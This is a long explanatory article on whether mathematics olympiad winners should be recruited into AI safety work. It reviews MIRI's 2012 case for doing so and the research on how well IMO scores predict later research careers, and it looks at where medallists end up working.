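# From mathematics olympiads to work on the risks of advanced AI: the evidence on careers and recruitment

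## Mathematics competitions and the case for recruiting from them

Since about 2012, a few charities and funders have tried to interest winners of school mathematics competitions in the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have run free summer camps, posted books to medallists and paid for courses. Many of the people involved belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. They hope that some of these teenagers will go on to do work that reduces catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a global disaster, and especially existential risk, which covers those disasters that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future.

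### How the olympiad works

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the yearly world competition for school students. Seven countries took part in the first, in Romania in 1959. The 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai in July, had 666 contestants from 117 countries and territories, both records according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

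Each country may send up to six students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), normally the winners of its own national olympiad. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, they must be under twenty or only just over, and must have been at school as recently as the December before the contest. Students may compete more than once, and one member of the 2026 American team was at his fourth IMO, so fewer people have competed than the sum of the yearly totals suggests.

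It is harder to make the IMO team in some countries than in others. The American route starts with a set of contests that about 300,000 students around the world take each year. The strongest American scorers go on to a summer training camp, and six of them make the team. The seventh-best American does not appear in the IMO's records, but might well have won a medal for a smaller country.

The exam takes two days. Each day, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry or number theory. They may not use calculators and must write complete proofs. Each solution earns 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*, only a few contestants reach 42 in any year, and sometimes nobody does.

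About half the contestants win a medal. Gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, or about a twelfth, a sixth and a quarter of contestants. The team leaders, sitting as a jury, set the boundaries after the marking, and they need a two-thirds majority to give medals to more than half the contestants. In 2026 they gave medals to 52%: 55 gold, 105 silver and 189 bronze (Myers, 2026, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*). So many contestants had tied on the same score that the nearest alternative was to award 36 fewer bronzes.

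A medal is therefore a rank within one year's field, and a single point can change which medal a contestant gets. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives the 2026 cut-offs as 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. Three of the six British contestants scored 22, one point short of silver. The cut-offs also move with the difficulty of the paper. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*, 24 points were enough for gold in 2021, but a bronze took 23 in 2022. Recruiting from the IMO also means recruiting mostly boys, since the same table shows that only 69 of the 630 contestants in 2025 were girls.

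Other school subjects have olympiads too. *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals* (Singapore Ministry of Education, 2026) lists 375 participants in that year's informatics olympiad (programming and algorithms), 363 in chemistry, 302 in biology and more than 400 in physics. An AI olympiad, only in its third year, drew 440.

### What the work consists of

AI safety is technical research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. Most of it today is experimental. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how the inner workings of neural networks produce their outputs, and look for training methods that make a model do what its developers intended. They also design safeguards in case training fails. This work requires programming, statistics and good judgment about experiments, and only a small part of the field involves proving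 theorems. AI policy work consists of drafting and analysing laws, technical standards and international agreements, and advising the officials who apply them. Mathematicians may be good at policy work, as may lawyers and economists.

In 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian charity then called the Singularity Institute, thought it needed mathematicians to achieve its aim of "Friendly AI", a machine far more capable than people, with goals that would stay good for them. The best record of the reasoning is an argument from October 2013, which MIRI (2014) published in edited form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, debated three critics. One was Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, the main funder of olympiad outreach. The others were two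 young Stanford scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky argues that a machine risks disaster each time it rewrites its own code, because a single error could permanently change its goals. He thinks testing gives only limited assurance. A thousand safe draws from a barrel are good evidence about the next draw from that barrel, but testing a machine and then relying on a far more capable version is like drawing from a different barrel. He and Muehlhauser therefore wanted some of the system's properties proved, in addition to ordinary testing and engineering safeguards. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software but warned that the real problem would be much harder. Nobody had the mathematics for proofs about a machine that reasons about and alters itself. Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist, was working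 on one part of it, a way for a formal system to assign probabilities to statements about itself.

Muehlhauser also favored technical research because it seemed to attract cleverer people than strategy research did, and those people could then think about strategy too. This was a sensible aim for a small charity, but it makes MIRI's demand for mathematicians weaker evidence that the work needed them, since part of the work's appeal to MIRI was that mathematicians liked it.

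Steinhardt was not persuaded. He said that different people have different relevant skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for this job. He also doubted that developers had to build safety in from the beginning. Later developments have mostly supported his first point. Today's powerful systems are neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and the work of making them safe resembles laboratory science more than logic. MIRI itself had turned towards policy by 2024, when a reader of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked whether an organisation built for foundational research could make a difference there. Anyone who wants to recruit olympiad winners today has to argue from their general ability, and can no longer rely much on the need for new theorems.

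### The argument of 2012

Muehlhauser made the case for recruiting young people in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky had founded. He wrote that work on AI risk needs people who can invent new mathematics. He argued that young people are more open to radical ideas, have not yet settled into careers where they compete for status, and are better at inventing mathematics because the mind declines with age.

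In a second post, *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (June 2012), he wrote that a member of the team should have mathematical skill "probably at the IMO medal-winning level" and be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. He admitted that the number of such people might be close to zero, and proposed training some. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest of these traits to change, so he would start with people who already had it, teach them about rationality and AI risk, and keep the few who became committed. He would then give the most trustworthy and hard-working of them a three-month trial.

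The case for recruiting from mathematics competitions rests on three claims. First, one exceptional recruit may be worth many good ones in this kind of work. Second, the competitions have already found people with exceptional ability, at no cost to the recruiter. Third, a seventeen-year-old has not yet chosen a career, so a book or a conversation may still influence the choice.

Evan Chen, an American olympiad coach who blogs as vEnhance, came to believe that one of the two main benefits of contests is the network they build among gifted students with similar interests. If he is right, a recruiter who wins over one contestant may reach that contestant's friends too.

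Muehlhauser's first post also outlined much of what funders later paid for. He proposed a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, SPARC, at roughly $30,000, and wanted to send books to bright students and attend the IMO. He hoped to build a network so that every promising student would have somebody to talk to next. He thought one of the institute's best tools was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long online novel about a boy wizard who reasons like a scientist.

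The two posts lack data. Muehlhauser offered no figures to show that contest results predict original research or that a recruiter can teach commitment to a cause.

### The first objections

Readers noticed. One commenter on the second post had won a medal at an international science olympiad, after handing in the first round's homework just in time and not quite finished, and remembered the questions as quite easy. Of the two teammates whose later lives this commenter knew about, both were studying medicine, "to make money". Medals might be a fair way to find bright mathematicians, the commenter thought, but they do not select for altruism or commitment. Anyone who wants those as well should begin with a much larger pool than the IMO's medallists, who number fewer than 500 a year. (That summer's IMO produced 276.)

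Muehlhauser replied that he had written "medal-winning *level*", and that other results could show it too. This answers the concern about the size of the pool, but it also implies that a medal is only a rough marker of that level. Others in the discussion said outright that most people at that level have no medal and that some medallists are not at that level. One medallist added that, if things had gone slightly differently, people with the same ability would usually have missed out on a medal, which is plausible given the arithmetic of the cut-offs.

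A commenter who had helped choose SPARC's students gave a better defence. This commenter agreed that contests miss most talented people, but said that they seldom pick out anyone who isn't talented, and that almost no other external sign of talent works as well before people start research careers. Someone suggested original research as a better sign. The reply was that few teenagers have the chance to do any, and that when they do, it is hard to tell how much of the result is the student's work and how much is the adviser's.

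This defence depends on how well contest scores predict success in research, which has to be tested statistically. Commenters also pointed out that training for contests differs from training for research, and that many successful contestants had tutors or mathematician parents, in which case their medals partly reflect family advantages.

The critics got no such answer on altruism and commitment. Muehlhauser planned to look for these traits after finding the mathematicians, which works only if enough mathematicians have them or can acquire them. One commenter saw a deeper problem with the list of criteria, arguing that a highly rational person would be unsure about morality and ready to abandon AI risk if they heard a better argument. A recruiter who insists on deep commitment may therefore turn away the people with the best judgement.

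The claim about age also held up poorly. A reader of the first post quoted a 1988 review by the psychologist Simonton, which found that mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties. The same reader then remembered once citing other studies that found the middle-aged most productive. The disagreement matters little here, because a teenager's career is still open however productive mathematicians are at forty.

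There was also disagreement about whether companies were already recruiting contestants. An IMO gold medallist reported that nobody had called in twenty years, while a silver medallist in informatics said financial firms and start-ups had been in touch many times. These accounts come from people who already read LessWrong, and they leave out contestants with no interest in AI risk.

### From a medal to useful work

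The path that recruiters have in mind has five steps, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. Somebody finds the student's ability. Statistical studies that follow contestants into adult research can show how good contests are at this.
2. The student hears of the risk. Surveys that ask people in the field how they first came across it bear on this step, as do organisers' reports on whom their books and camps reached.
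3. The student takes the risk seriously. Here the best sources are life histories, and surveys that ask what changed people's minds.
4. The student enters relevant work. Counts of medallists' careers show how many do.
5. The student does work that would not otherwise have been done. Only a test of cause and effect can settle this, ideally one that compares similar students who did and did not get the offer.

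Recruitment loses people at each stage, and the losses compound. If, to use invented numbers, half of the 276 medallists of 2012 heard of the risk, a fifth of those took it seriously, and a quarter of those went into the field, it would gain about seven people. Seven would justify the effort if ability matters as much as claimed in the 2012 argument, but not if most of them would have entered the field anyway.

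Three terms help to keep the last two steps apart. The base rate is the share of a whole group, such as all IMO contestants, who end up in a given career. The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened to its students and what would have happened to them without it. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that comes from who was chosen, and not from anything the programme did. When an organiser compares former students with the base rate, the gap contains both effects:

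*observed gap = counterfactual effect + selection effect*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 contestants attend a camp and 8 of them (20%) later work on AI safety, against a base rate of 2%. Perhaps the camp chose students who were already reading about AI, and 15% of them would have entered the field anyway. Then 13 points of the 18-point gap are a selection effect, and the other 5 are the camp's counterfactual effect, which amounts to two additional people.

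Even those two recruits may add less than two people's work. If a recruit takes a job that someone nearly as good would have filled, the world gains only the difference in how well they would do it, and loses whatever the recruit would have done instead.

Nobody could check any of this in 2012. One sceptic of the plan warned that a high-school recruit would need five to ten more years of study before doing even basic research, and was told that this left plenty of time to get them interested. Those years have now passed, and a contestant who was seventeen in the summer of 2012 is now thirty-one.

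## Do olympiad results predict later research?

Olympiad results predict later research in mathematics. The main evidence comes from the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, who studied the later publications of twenty years of IMO contestants. It is less clear whether the same scores predict good work on AI safety, because none of the studies below measured safety research.

### The contestants of 1981 to 2000

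For *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) copied the names of all contestants from 1981 to 2000 from the IMO's website. They kept only the last year for anyone who had competed more than once, which left 4,710 people. They searched for these names in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer database of more than 200,000 mathematicians and their doctorates. They took each person's papers and citations up to 2015 from MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's index of the literature. They also recorded who had won a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, which is limited to people of about forty or younger, and who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour with no age limit.

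Agarwal and Gaule began with the full list of teenage contestants, so their data include the ones who left mathematics. Success stories about the olympiad usually miss these people because they begin with a famous mathematician and work back to a medal. But the data count those who left as zeros, so a contestant who became a brilliant biologist looks the same as one who never did any research.

The table gives their results. Some of the averages come from *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier draft of the same study. The right-hand column adjusts for differences between countries and between years.

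| Outcome | All contestants | Change with each extra IMO point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point |
| Doctorate from a top-ten department | 7% | +0.5 percentage points |
| Mathematics papers | 3.2 on average | +2.6% |
| Citations of those papers | 34.5 on average | +4.3% |
| Speaker at the International Congress | 1% | +0.1 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |

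The average contestant scored 16 points out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. A contestant who scored 27, one standard deviation above the average, was therefore about 11 percentage points more likely than the average contestant to take a doctorate in mathematics, and published roughly a third more papers. Points on the two hardest problems predicted these outcomes more strongly than points on the other four.

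High scorers might publish more only because more of them become mathematicians. To check this, the economists looked in their 2018 draft at only the 1,023 contestants who took a mathematics doctorate. Among them, each extra point was still associated with about 2% more papers and 4% more citations. The link was weaker but remained when the economists compared people who had competed in the same year and attended the same graduate school.

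However, the score alone accounts for only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, papers and citations. The Fields Medal figures also rest on just nine or so people (0.2% of 4,710).

### Does the medal itself help?

A high score could help a career even if it didn't reflect ability. A gold medal might get a student into a better university or encourage them to pursue mathematics. Agarwal and Gaulé tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver. Contestants with these scores are almost equally good, and they can't aim for the cut-off because nobody knows it during the exam. If gold medals boosted careers, the share of contestants who later earned doctorates should jump between 29 and 30 points.

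The economists pooled all contestants within five points of a cut-off for gold, silver or bronze, which gave them 3,347 observations. They fitted a straight line on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the lines there. They found no jump. Contestants just above a cut-off were 0.8 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics doctorate, with a standard error of 3.1 points, and the gaps for papers and citations were also close to zero.

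This rules out a big effect of medal colour on academic careers in mathematics, but not a modest one. In this group, 28% took a doctorate, and with that standard error the true effect on that share could be anything from a fall of about seven percentage points to a rise of about five.

Score was also linked to later research among contestants with the same medal. Each extra point was associated with a rise in the chance of a doctorate of 3 percentage points among gold medallists and 1 percentage point among bronze medallists. Among silver medallists, score had no clear link with doctorates and only a weak one with papers and citations. Contestants list their medals on their CVs but seldom their scores, so a few extra points probably didn't help their careers directly.

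People on both sides of the cut-off had trained for the olympiad, made the team and spent a week among other contestants, so the cut-off test does not measure the value of those experiences. Training clearly raises scores. In a randomised trial from February 2026, Gaule and Agarwal offered some students a place on an advanced combinatorics course, and among those who later reached the IMO, the students with a place did better on the combinatorics problems. The economist Calaway argues that teachers who run mathematics clubs and competitions cause students to win honours, enter selective universities and take up scientific careers.

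Whether a score comes from a gift or from years of practice matters a good deal to a funder who hopes to produce researchers by paying for olympiad training, but the cut-off test does not help that funder. Somebody who only wants to find able people can mostly ignore the question, as long as the score predicts later research.

### Gold medallists and other mathematicians

Agarwal and Gaule also compared the 145 gold medallists and 520 silver or bronze medallists who had earned mathematics doctorates with mathematicians who had never been to an IMO. They drew the second group from everyone in the Genealogy Project who earned a doctorate between 1990 and 2010, about 89,000 people, and singled out the 9,049 who had studied at ten leading departments, including Princeton, Harvard and Cambridge.

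The medallists had more papers and citations than graduates of the leading departments, and gold medallists had the most. The gap was much wider for the highest honours, with a gold medallist fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of a top-ten department.

That ratio is easy to overinterpret. It compares two very small numbers, and the 2018 draft gave it as "two order of magnitudes", or about a hundred. The Fields Medal's age limit also favours people who start early, as the IMO does. But the pattern does not depend on one prize, since gold medallists were also far more likely to speak at the International Congress. Of the 22 Fields Medals awarded from 1994 to 2014, twelve went to former IMO medallists, eleven of whom had won gold.

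This is the study's most encouraging result for recruiters. The 2012 argument was that one exceptional person may be worth many good ones, and in this study contest results predict exceptional achievement better than they predict routine output.

### The gap between rich and poor countries

About half the contestants came from countries that the World Bank classed as high-income in 2000, and 11% came from low-income countries. Of the contestants from high-income countries, 26% took a mathematics doctorate. Contestants from low-income countries with the same IMO score were 15 percentage points less likely to take one. According to Agarwal and Gaule, they also produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from high-income countries.

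These last two percentages are too high as they stand. Many contestants have no papers, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every count before taking logs. Their estimates for low-income countries were −0.337 for papers and −0.560 for citations, and they read these directly as percentages. That shortcut works for small numbers but not for numbers of this size. The proper conversions are

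1 − e^(−0.337) ≈ 29% and 1 − e^(−0.560) ≈ 43%,

and even these are gaps in "papers plus one" and "citations plus one". The existence of the gap is not in doubt, because both estimates are more than eight times their standard errors.

"Equally talented" here means "with the same score", but students with the same score may differ in underlying ability. A medal can be a poor student's way into a good university, so students in poor countries may train harder for it, and the same score would then reflect less ability. Rich countries have better camps and coaches, which has the opposite effect. Agarwal and Gaule also point to weaker universities at home and the need to earn money soon, but say they cannot tell these explanations apart.

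In the draft, the gap in papers and citations between contestants from poor and rich countries was no longer statistically significant among those who took a mathematics doctorate. Poor countries seem to lose mathematicians mostly before graduate school, although the few who get that far may be unusually determined. Scholarships could therefore plausibly change more careers in poor countries than in rich ones, but the study did not test any.

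*Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists* provides some independent evidence that home country matters. It describes a web search for 2,785 medallists from 1986 to 2005, whose careers differed by home country despite similar mathematical talent. The study examines where medallists went and does not provide a second test of whether scores predict research.

### Prizes and the other science olympiads

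In *Finding Young Einsteins*, a conference paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research in the United States, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) widened the question to the olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. They used the competitions' websites to list 37,244 contestants from 141 countries, covering 1959 to 2022. They then chose 126 scientific awards, including the Nobel Prizes, using traffic to each award's Wikipedia page as a guide to its importance. They checked which contestants were among the roughly 2,100 people who won one of these awards between 2010 and 2023.

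Former olympiad contestants made up 107 of the winners, or 5%. IMO contestants won 82% of the prizes that went to former contestants, and 12.6% of the mathematics prizes. Informatics contestants won ten prizes, physics contestants nine, chemistry contestants one and biology contestants none.

According to the paper, about one in 56 IMO gold medallists won a prize, against one in 862 former undergraduates of Caltech, the most successful of ten leading universities. Compared with undergraduates from all ten, medallists from any of the five olympiads were about 10 times as likely to win a prize. The multiple was about 70 for an IMO gold, 24 for an IMO silver, 9 for an IMO bronze and 17 for a gold in informatics. Medallists in chemistry and biology had no detectable advantage.

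The university comparison exaggerates the medallists' advantage. Its 813,481 people are apparently undergraduates of every subject, so future lawyers and novelists are counted among those who didn't win a science prize. Caltech, where nearly everyone studies science or engineering, ranks first. The university group also includes students who enrolled as late as 2009, while the last medallists in the comparison competed in 2003 and have had longer to win a prize. The earlier comparison with people who held mathematics doctorates was fairer, and the medallists still did much better.

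To study a more common outcome than winning prizes, Agarwal and colleagues checked how many of the top 100 scorers in each of the five olympiads of 2000 had a doctorate. Of these 500 people, 58% did, compared with about 1% of Americans. The share was about two-thirds in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and just under half in biology and informatics. Top scorers in chemistry hardly ever win the prizes, even though they earn doctorates about as often as those in mathematics.

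Biology olympiad results predict much less well than mathematics results partly because the biology olympiad started only in 1990, so its oldest contestants are barely past fifty. This explains less of the gap for chemistry, whose olympiad dates from 1968. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that mathematics contests may draw on a larger pool of students, or that their problems may test something that matters across science. They doubt that the gap arises because laboratory subjects depend more on equipment and luck, since IMO contestants also win prizes outside mathematics. But they have won only 11 such prizes, about an eighth of the IMO's total, so equipment and luck may still explain much of the difference.

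The numbers are also unsettled. In a newer version with the same title, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) put the medallists' share of top prizes at 10%, their advantage over graduates of leading universities at 20 times, and the success rate of IMO gold medallists at 3 in 100, all nearly double the figures from ten months earlier. Agarwal and Gaule also have a stake in the answer because they founded the Global Talent Fund, which gives scholarships to olympiad medallists, as they acknowledge in *The Talent Equation* (2025). Others can check the raw data, which is public, but for now the exact multiples deserve less trust than the ranking, with mathematics first and gold ahead of bronze.

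### Early stars and late ones

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, seem to contradict all this. They reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 leading adult scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and concluded that early stars and adult stars are mostly different people. In chess, for example, the world's top ten players under 14 and the later adult top ten were nearly 90% different people. None of the datasets covers the olympiads.

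The two findings are compatible because the groups differ so much in size. Athletes who reach international junior championships are about 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach senior ones, yet more than 70% of senior internationals come from the others, who make up over 99% of young athletes. Similarly, IMO contestants win mathematics prizes at a remarkably high rate, but people who never went to an IMO win 87% of them. A recruiter who considers only medallists will be choosing from a very good group but will miss most of the people worth finding.

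Güllich and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, among the very best adults, those who reached the top had done worse when young than those just below them. For example, chess players who reached the world's top three as adults had lower ratings at 14 than those who peaked between fourth and tenth. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes a reply by Michel Nivard, who argues that this pattern comes from studying only the elite. If people can enter an elite group through either early promise or outstanding later work, those who got in without early promise must have done especially good later work. The two will then look negatively related within the group even if they are positively related in the population. The objection is a good one wherever early success helps people enter the group. Recruiters choose among teenagers rather than Nobel laureates,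 so the population-wide link is the relevant one for them.

### Contest skill and research skill

An IMO problem has a known solution, and a contestant must find it within hours, alone and without books. A researcher has to choose the problem, can read and consult colleagues, and may spend a year on it or discover that the question was badly posed. Agarwal and Gaule list most of these differences. They add that some people do excellent mathematics without liking contests or doing well in them, and that others discover the subject only after their teens.

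The correlation shows that contest results have some predictive value despite these differences, but it does not show which traits explain it. Solving hard problems is part of research, so some of the skill must carry over. A teenager who spends years on olympiad problems probably also loves mathematics and works hard at it, and either trait would help in a research career. Which traits explain the correlation matters for recruitment into another field, because a love of mathematics may keep somebody in mathematics.

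None of these studies compared contests with the alternatives, either. The 2012 defence of contests was that almost no other sign of talent works as well at that age. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as an open question, since nobody knows how well school grades or university entrance exams would predict later research. An afternoon's conversation between the student and an experienced mathematician might be a better predictor than either.

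### From mathematics to AI safety

What a recruiter can expect from a student is a product:

*expected contribution = chance of entering the field × value of the work if they enter*

In mathematics, both terms rise with IMO score, but no one has measured either against contest scores for AI safety. There, the first term could fall as scores rise, because the best contestants have the most attractive alternatives, including mathematics itself. Those alternatives may also have changed since the 1990s. In *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, the blogger xquant estimates that the share of gold medallists who take doctorates has dropped by about one percent a year over fifteen years, and guesses that technology and finance are drawing them away.

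The second term depends partly on whom the recruiter is choosing between. If scores explain 8% of the variation among IMO contestants, the correlation is about 0.28. But all contestants have already survived national selection, and a narrow range of ability makes any test look weaker. The standard correction for this is

R = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²),

where r is the correlation in the group studied, and k is how many times more widely scores vary in the group of interest. Suppose, for illustration, that scores in a broader group of students varied twice as much. The correlation would be about 0.50, and scores would explain 25% of the variation. In a group where scores varied only half as much, the correlation would be 0.14, and they would explain just 2%. (The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout.)

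A contest result is most useful when a recruiter knows almost nothing else about a seventeen-year-old. It is much less useful to an employer whose shortlisted candidates already have strong degrees, published work and good results on a programming test. This favours using olympiad results to decide whom to invite to a summer camp rather than whom to hire.

Safety research today is mostly experimental, and the prize data are mixed on whether olympiad success predicts success in that kind of work. Informatics medals predict prizes moderately well, IMO contestants have won a few prizes outside mathematics, and medals in the laboratory sciences predict almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues mention that three members of OpenAI's founding team were olympiad contestants, but they picked these examples because the people had succeeded, and building AI is different work from making it safe.

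Some of the advantage probably carries over to safety research, which also involves hard technical problems. But there is little reason to expect multiples of 50 or 70, which describe the highest honours in a field that closely resembles the contest. Organisations that train safety researchers could measure how much carries over with little effort. They would record applicants' olympiad results, keep them from the people who select and supervise the trainees, and a few years later ask reviewers who have not seen the results to rate each person's research.

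## Where gifted students and medallists live and work

Most of the olympiad medallists whose careers anyone has traced work in universities, software or finance. AI safety recruiters therefore compete with mathematics departments, Google and trading firms, some of which try to attract contestants who are still at school.

### Children chosen by a test

One of the longest records of gifted students' careers is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. He found students through testing rather than contests, giving children of about 13 the SAT, an American university entrance test, because school tests were too easy to separate the good from the exceptional. Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski now run the study at Vanderbilt University. According to Business Insider's *Psychologists studied 5,000 genius kids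 for 45 years*, it covers 5,000 people in five cohorts. All of them scored in the top 1% for their age, and some in the top 0.01%.

In one cohort of 1,600 people, 560 (35%) earned doctorates, compared with about 1% of all Americans and 58% of the top olympiad scorers of 2000. Family background probably explains part of the 35%, since these people came from families that entered them for a university entrance test at 13.

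Many of these children never became scientists. When Benbow and Lubinski followed up the oldest cohorts in middle age, they found lawyers, doctors, executives and teachers as well as professors and engineers. Men more often worked in engineering, computing and top management, while women more often worked in health care, teaching and general business, or looked after a family full-time. Benbow and Lubinski argue that interests, preferences about working hours, and whether a child was as good with words as with numbers help to explain the careers people chose. A high mathematics score at 13 is a much better sign that someone could do technical research than that they will want to.

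### Counting the medallists

xquant traced IMO gold medallists by hand, with four helpers and a lot of free time, and then plotted the results beside an older list by Tolga Yuret. The two lists don't quite match. Yuret had found more people in Japan and Korea, and xquant more in Eastern Europe. In xquant's data, between 75% and 95% of the gold medallists of the late 1990s went on to a doctorate, against 60% to 80% of those of the early 2010s. Most ended up in ordinary careers in universities, technology and finance. (One exception, Zhiyu Liu, turned down a scholarship to MIT and spent twelve years as a Buddhist monk.)

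Yuret's study, *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, covers gold, silver and bronze medallists from 1986 to 2005. Most of them had studied mathematics, and most of those who became academics stayed in mathematics. More than three quarters of the jobs outside universities were in software or in economics and finance.

In April 2026 Deedy Das, a venture capitalist at Menlo Ventures, published the largest and most recent count. He had written a program to search the web for about 18,000 people who had won medals in mathematics, informatics or physics over the previous 25 years, and he found about half of them. *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (听雨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, presents his figures alongside a smaller count by a user of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, who had looked up the American and Chinese IMO teams of 2006 to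 2016.

| Where they work | Medallists traced by Das | Chinese team members, 2006–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 36% | 47% (20 of 43) |
| Software and technology | 22% | 12% (5 of 43) |
| Finance | 12% | 16% (7 of 43) |
| A company they founded | 5% | not given |

Das's figures leave out medallists who are still students, and the four shares add up to only 75%. Some of the remaining 25% may be doctors. One of xquant's contacts said that medicine was once a common choice for South Korean medallists. The Nigerian contestants of 2006 to 2021 fit the general pattern. Condia found many of them in doctoral programmes and university posts, and most of the others in software and engineering.

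Das's most repeated claim, his calculation that medallists are 1,500 times as likely as ordinary people to become billionaires, deserves less attention. His summary, reposted on Sina, lists only about ten billionaires, and the figure seems to hold only if "ordinary people" means everyone on earth.

### The half nobody found

Das's percentages describe the medallists he could find. The share for all medallists also depends on the others:

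*share of all medallists = ½ × share of those traced + ½ × share of those not traced*

The true share of medallists working in finance would be 6% if nobody in the untraced half worked there, and 56% if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but moderate differences between the traced and the untraced would also change the shares. If the untraced were twice as likely as the traced to work in finance and half as likely to work in universities, 18% of all medallists would work in finance instead of 12%, and 27% would work in universities instead of 36%.

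A bias in that direction is likely, because academics put their names on papers and keep public web pages, whereas secretive hedge funds reveal little about their staff. xquant noticed that medallists who join one such fund, Renaissance Technologies, almost disappear from the internet. The researcher Kareem Carr objected that a web search mostly finds people who have done well, because disappointing careers leave fewer traces. Das accepted the point but thought his conclusions would still hold.

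Another gap in the data probably has the opposite effect. Das found Chinese names very hard to trace, so his count includes almost no one from China, the most successful country in the IMO's history. According to 听雨, 39 of the 43 Chinese team members took doctorates, 31 of them in mathematics. Those who went into finance did so only after the doctorate, while Americans who left academia usually did so straight after their first degree. 听雨's count may also be incomplete, because the eleven Chinese teams it covers had 66 places, and students who competed twice may not account for all of the difference between 66 and 43.

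The strongest contestants may also be the hardest to persuade to leave universities. In *Young Math Talents in the U.S*, Lyu (2025) followed winners of the American national olympiad and found that nearly half took a doctorate in mathematics or a related field such as physics, computer science or economics. Gold medallists were significantly more likely than those with an honourable mention to take higher degrees and stay in academia. Lyu found no such pattern among winners of the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates.

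### Going abroad

About half of the medallists in Yuret's study ended up working abroad, and Das got a similar figure. They studied in a small number of places. Yuret found that MIT alone had educated more foreign medallists than any country except the United States. In xquant's data, MIT's share of each year's gold medallists rose from zero in 1995 to about half. Its share is much smaller in Das's data, which also include silver and bronze medallists and other subjects. Of the medallists Das traced, 12% went to MIT as undergraduates, 7% to Cambridge and 3% to Sharif University of Technology in Iran.

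Contestants from rich countries leave too. Most of the former Australian contestants interviewed for UNSW's *What are the educational and career experiences of former Australian Olympians* (2022) saw advantages in taking a doctorate at one of a few elite American or British universities. They expected more rigorous teaching, more exceptional mathematicians to talk to, and better jobs afterwards. Britain has retained its medallists fairly well, according to xquant's summary of work by Julia Willemyns of the Centre for British Progress.

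Many contestants from poorer countries want to study in the United States but cannot. In *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal and Gaule (2021) describe a survey of 610 recent IMO participants that they ran with Ina Ganguli and Geoff Smith. Among participants from developing countries, 66% dreamed of studying in the United States and 25% managed it. The survey also asked participants to choose between hypothetical offers from universities in different countries, some with funding and some without. The researchers concluded from the answers that cost was a major obstacle.

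They then compared the careers of 2,200 medallists. Those who had moved to the United States produced four to six times as much scientific work as those who had stayed at home, and those who had moved to Britain produced more than twice as much. The differences remained after the economists allowed for the medallists' ability as teenagers. Migrants to the United States more often chose academic careers, and those who became academic mathematicians were more productive than academic mathematicians who had stayed at home.

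The economists estimate that paying for top foreign students to come to the United States could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42%. A simplified example, which is not their model, shows how such a gain could arise. Of 100 contestants, 25 move to the United States and produce 5 units of research each, while the other 75 stay at home and produce 1 each, for a total of 200 units. Each additional migrant adds 4 units, so a gain of 42%, or 84 units, requires 21 more people to move. That would bring the number of migrants to 46, well below the 66 who would like to go.

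The estimate's weak point is that it assumes new migrants would do as well as earlier ones. Universities choose whom to admit and fund using references and other work that an IMO score leaves out, so earlier migrants may have been stronger than their scores suggest. If half of the productivity gap comes from this selection effect, the same 21 people would add only 21%. The estimate is also for the world's total, so it doesn't measure what a country loses when its best mathematicians leave. Even so, scholarships have a lot of room to help, since the share of contestants who want to go is 41 percentage points higher than the share who do. The same barrier probably keeps some contestants out of AI safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

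### Can training produce more of them?

Scholarships don't reach students who never had the training to get noticed. Agarwal and Gaule (2026, *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*) tested whether a free online course could help. National olympiad organisations in 44 mostly developing countries nominated strong students, and 620 took part. Their average age was 16.5, and 23% were girls. Few were poor by local standards, and 76% had a parent with a degree.

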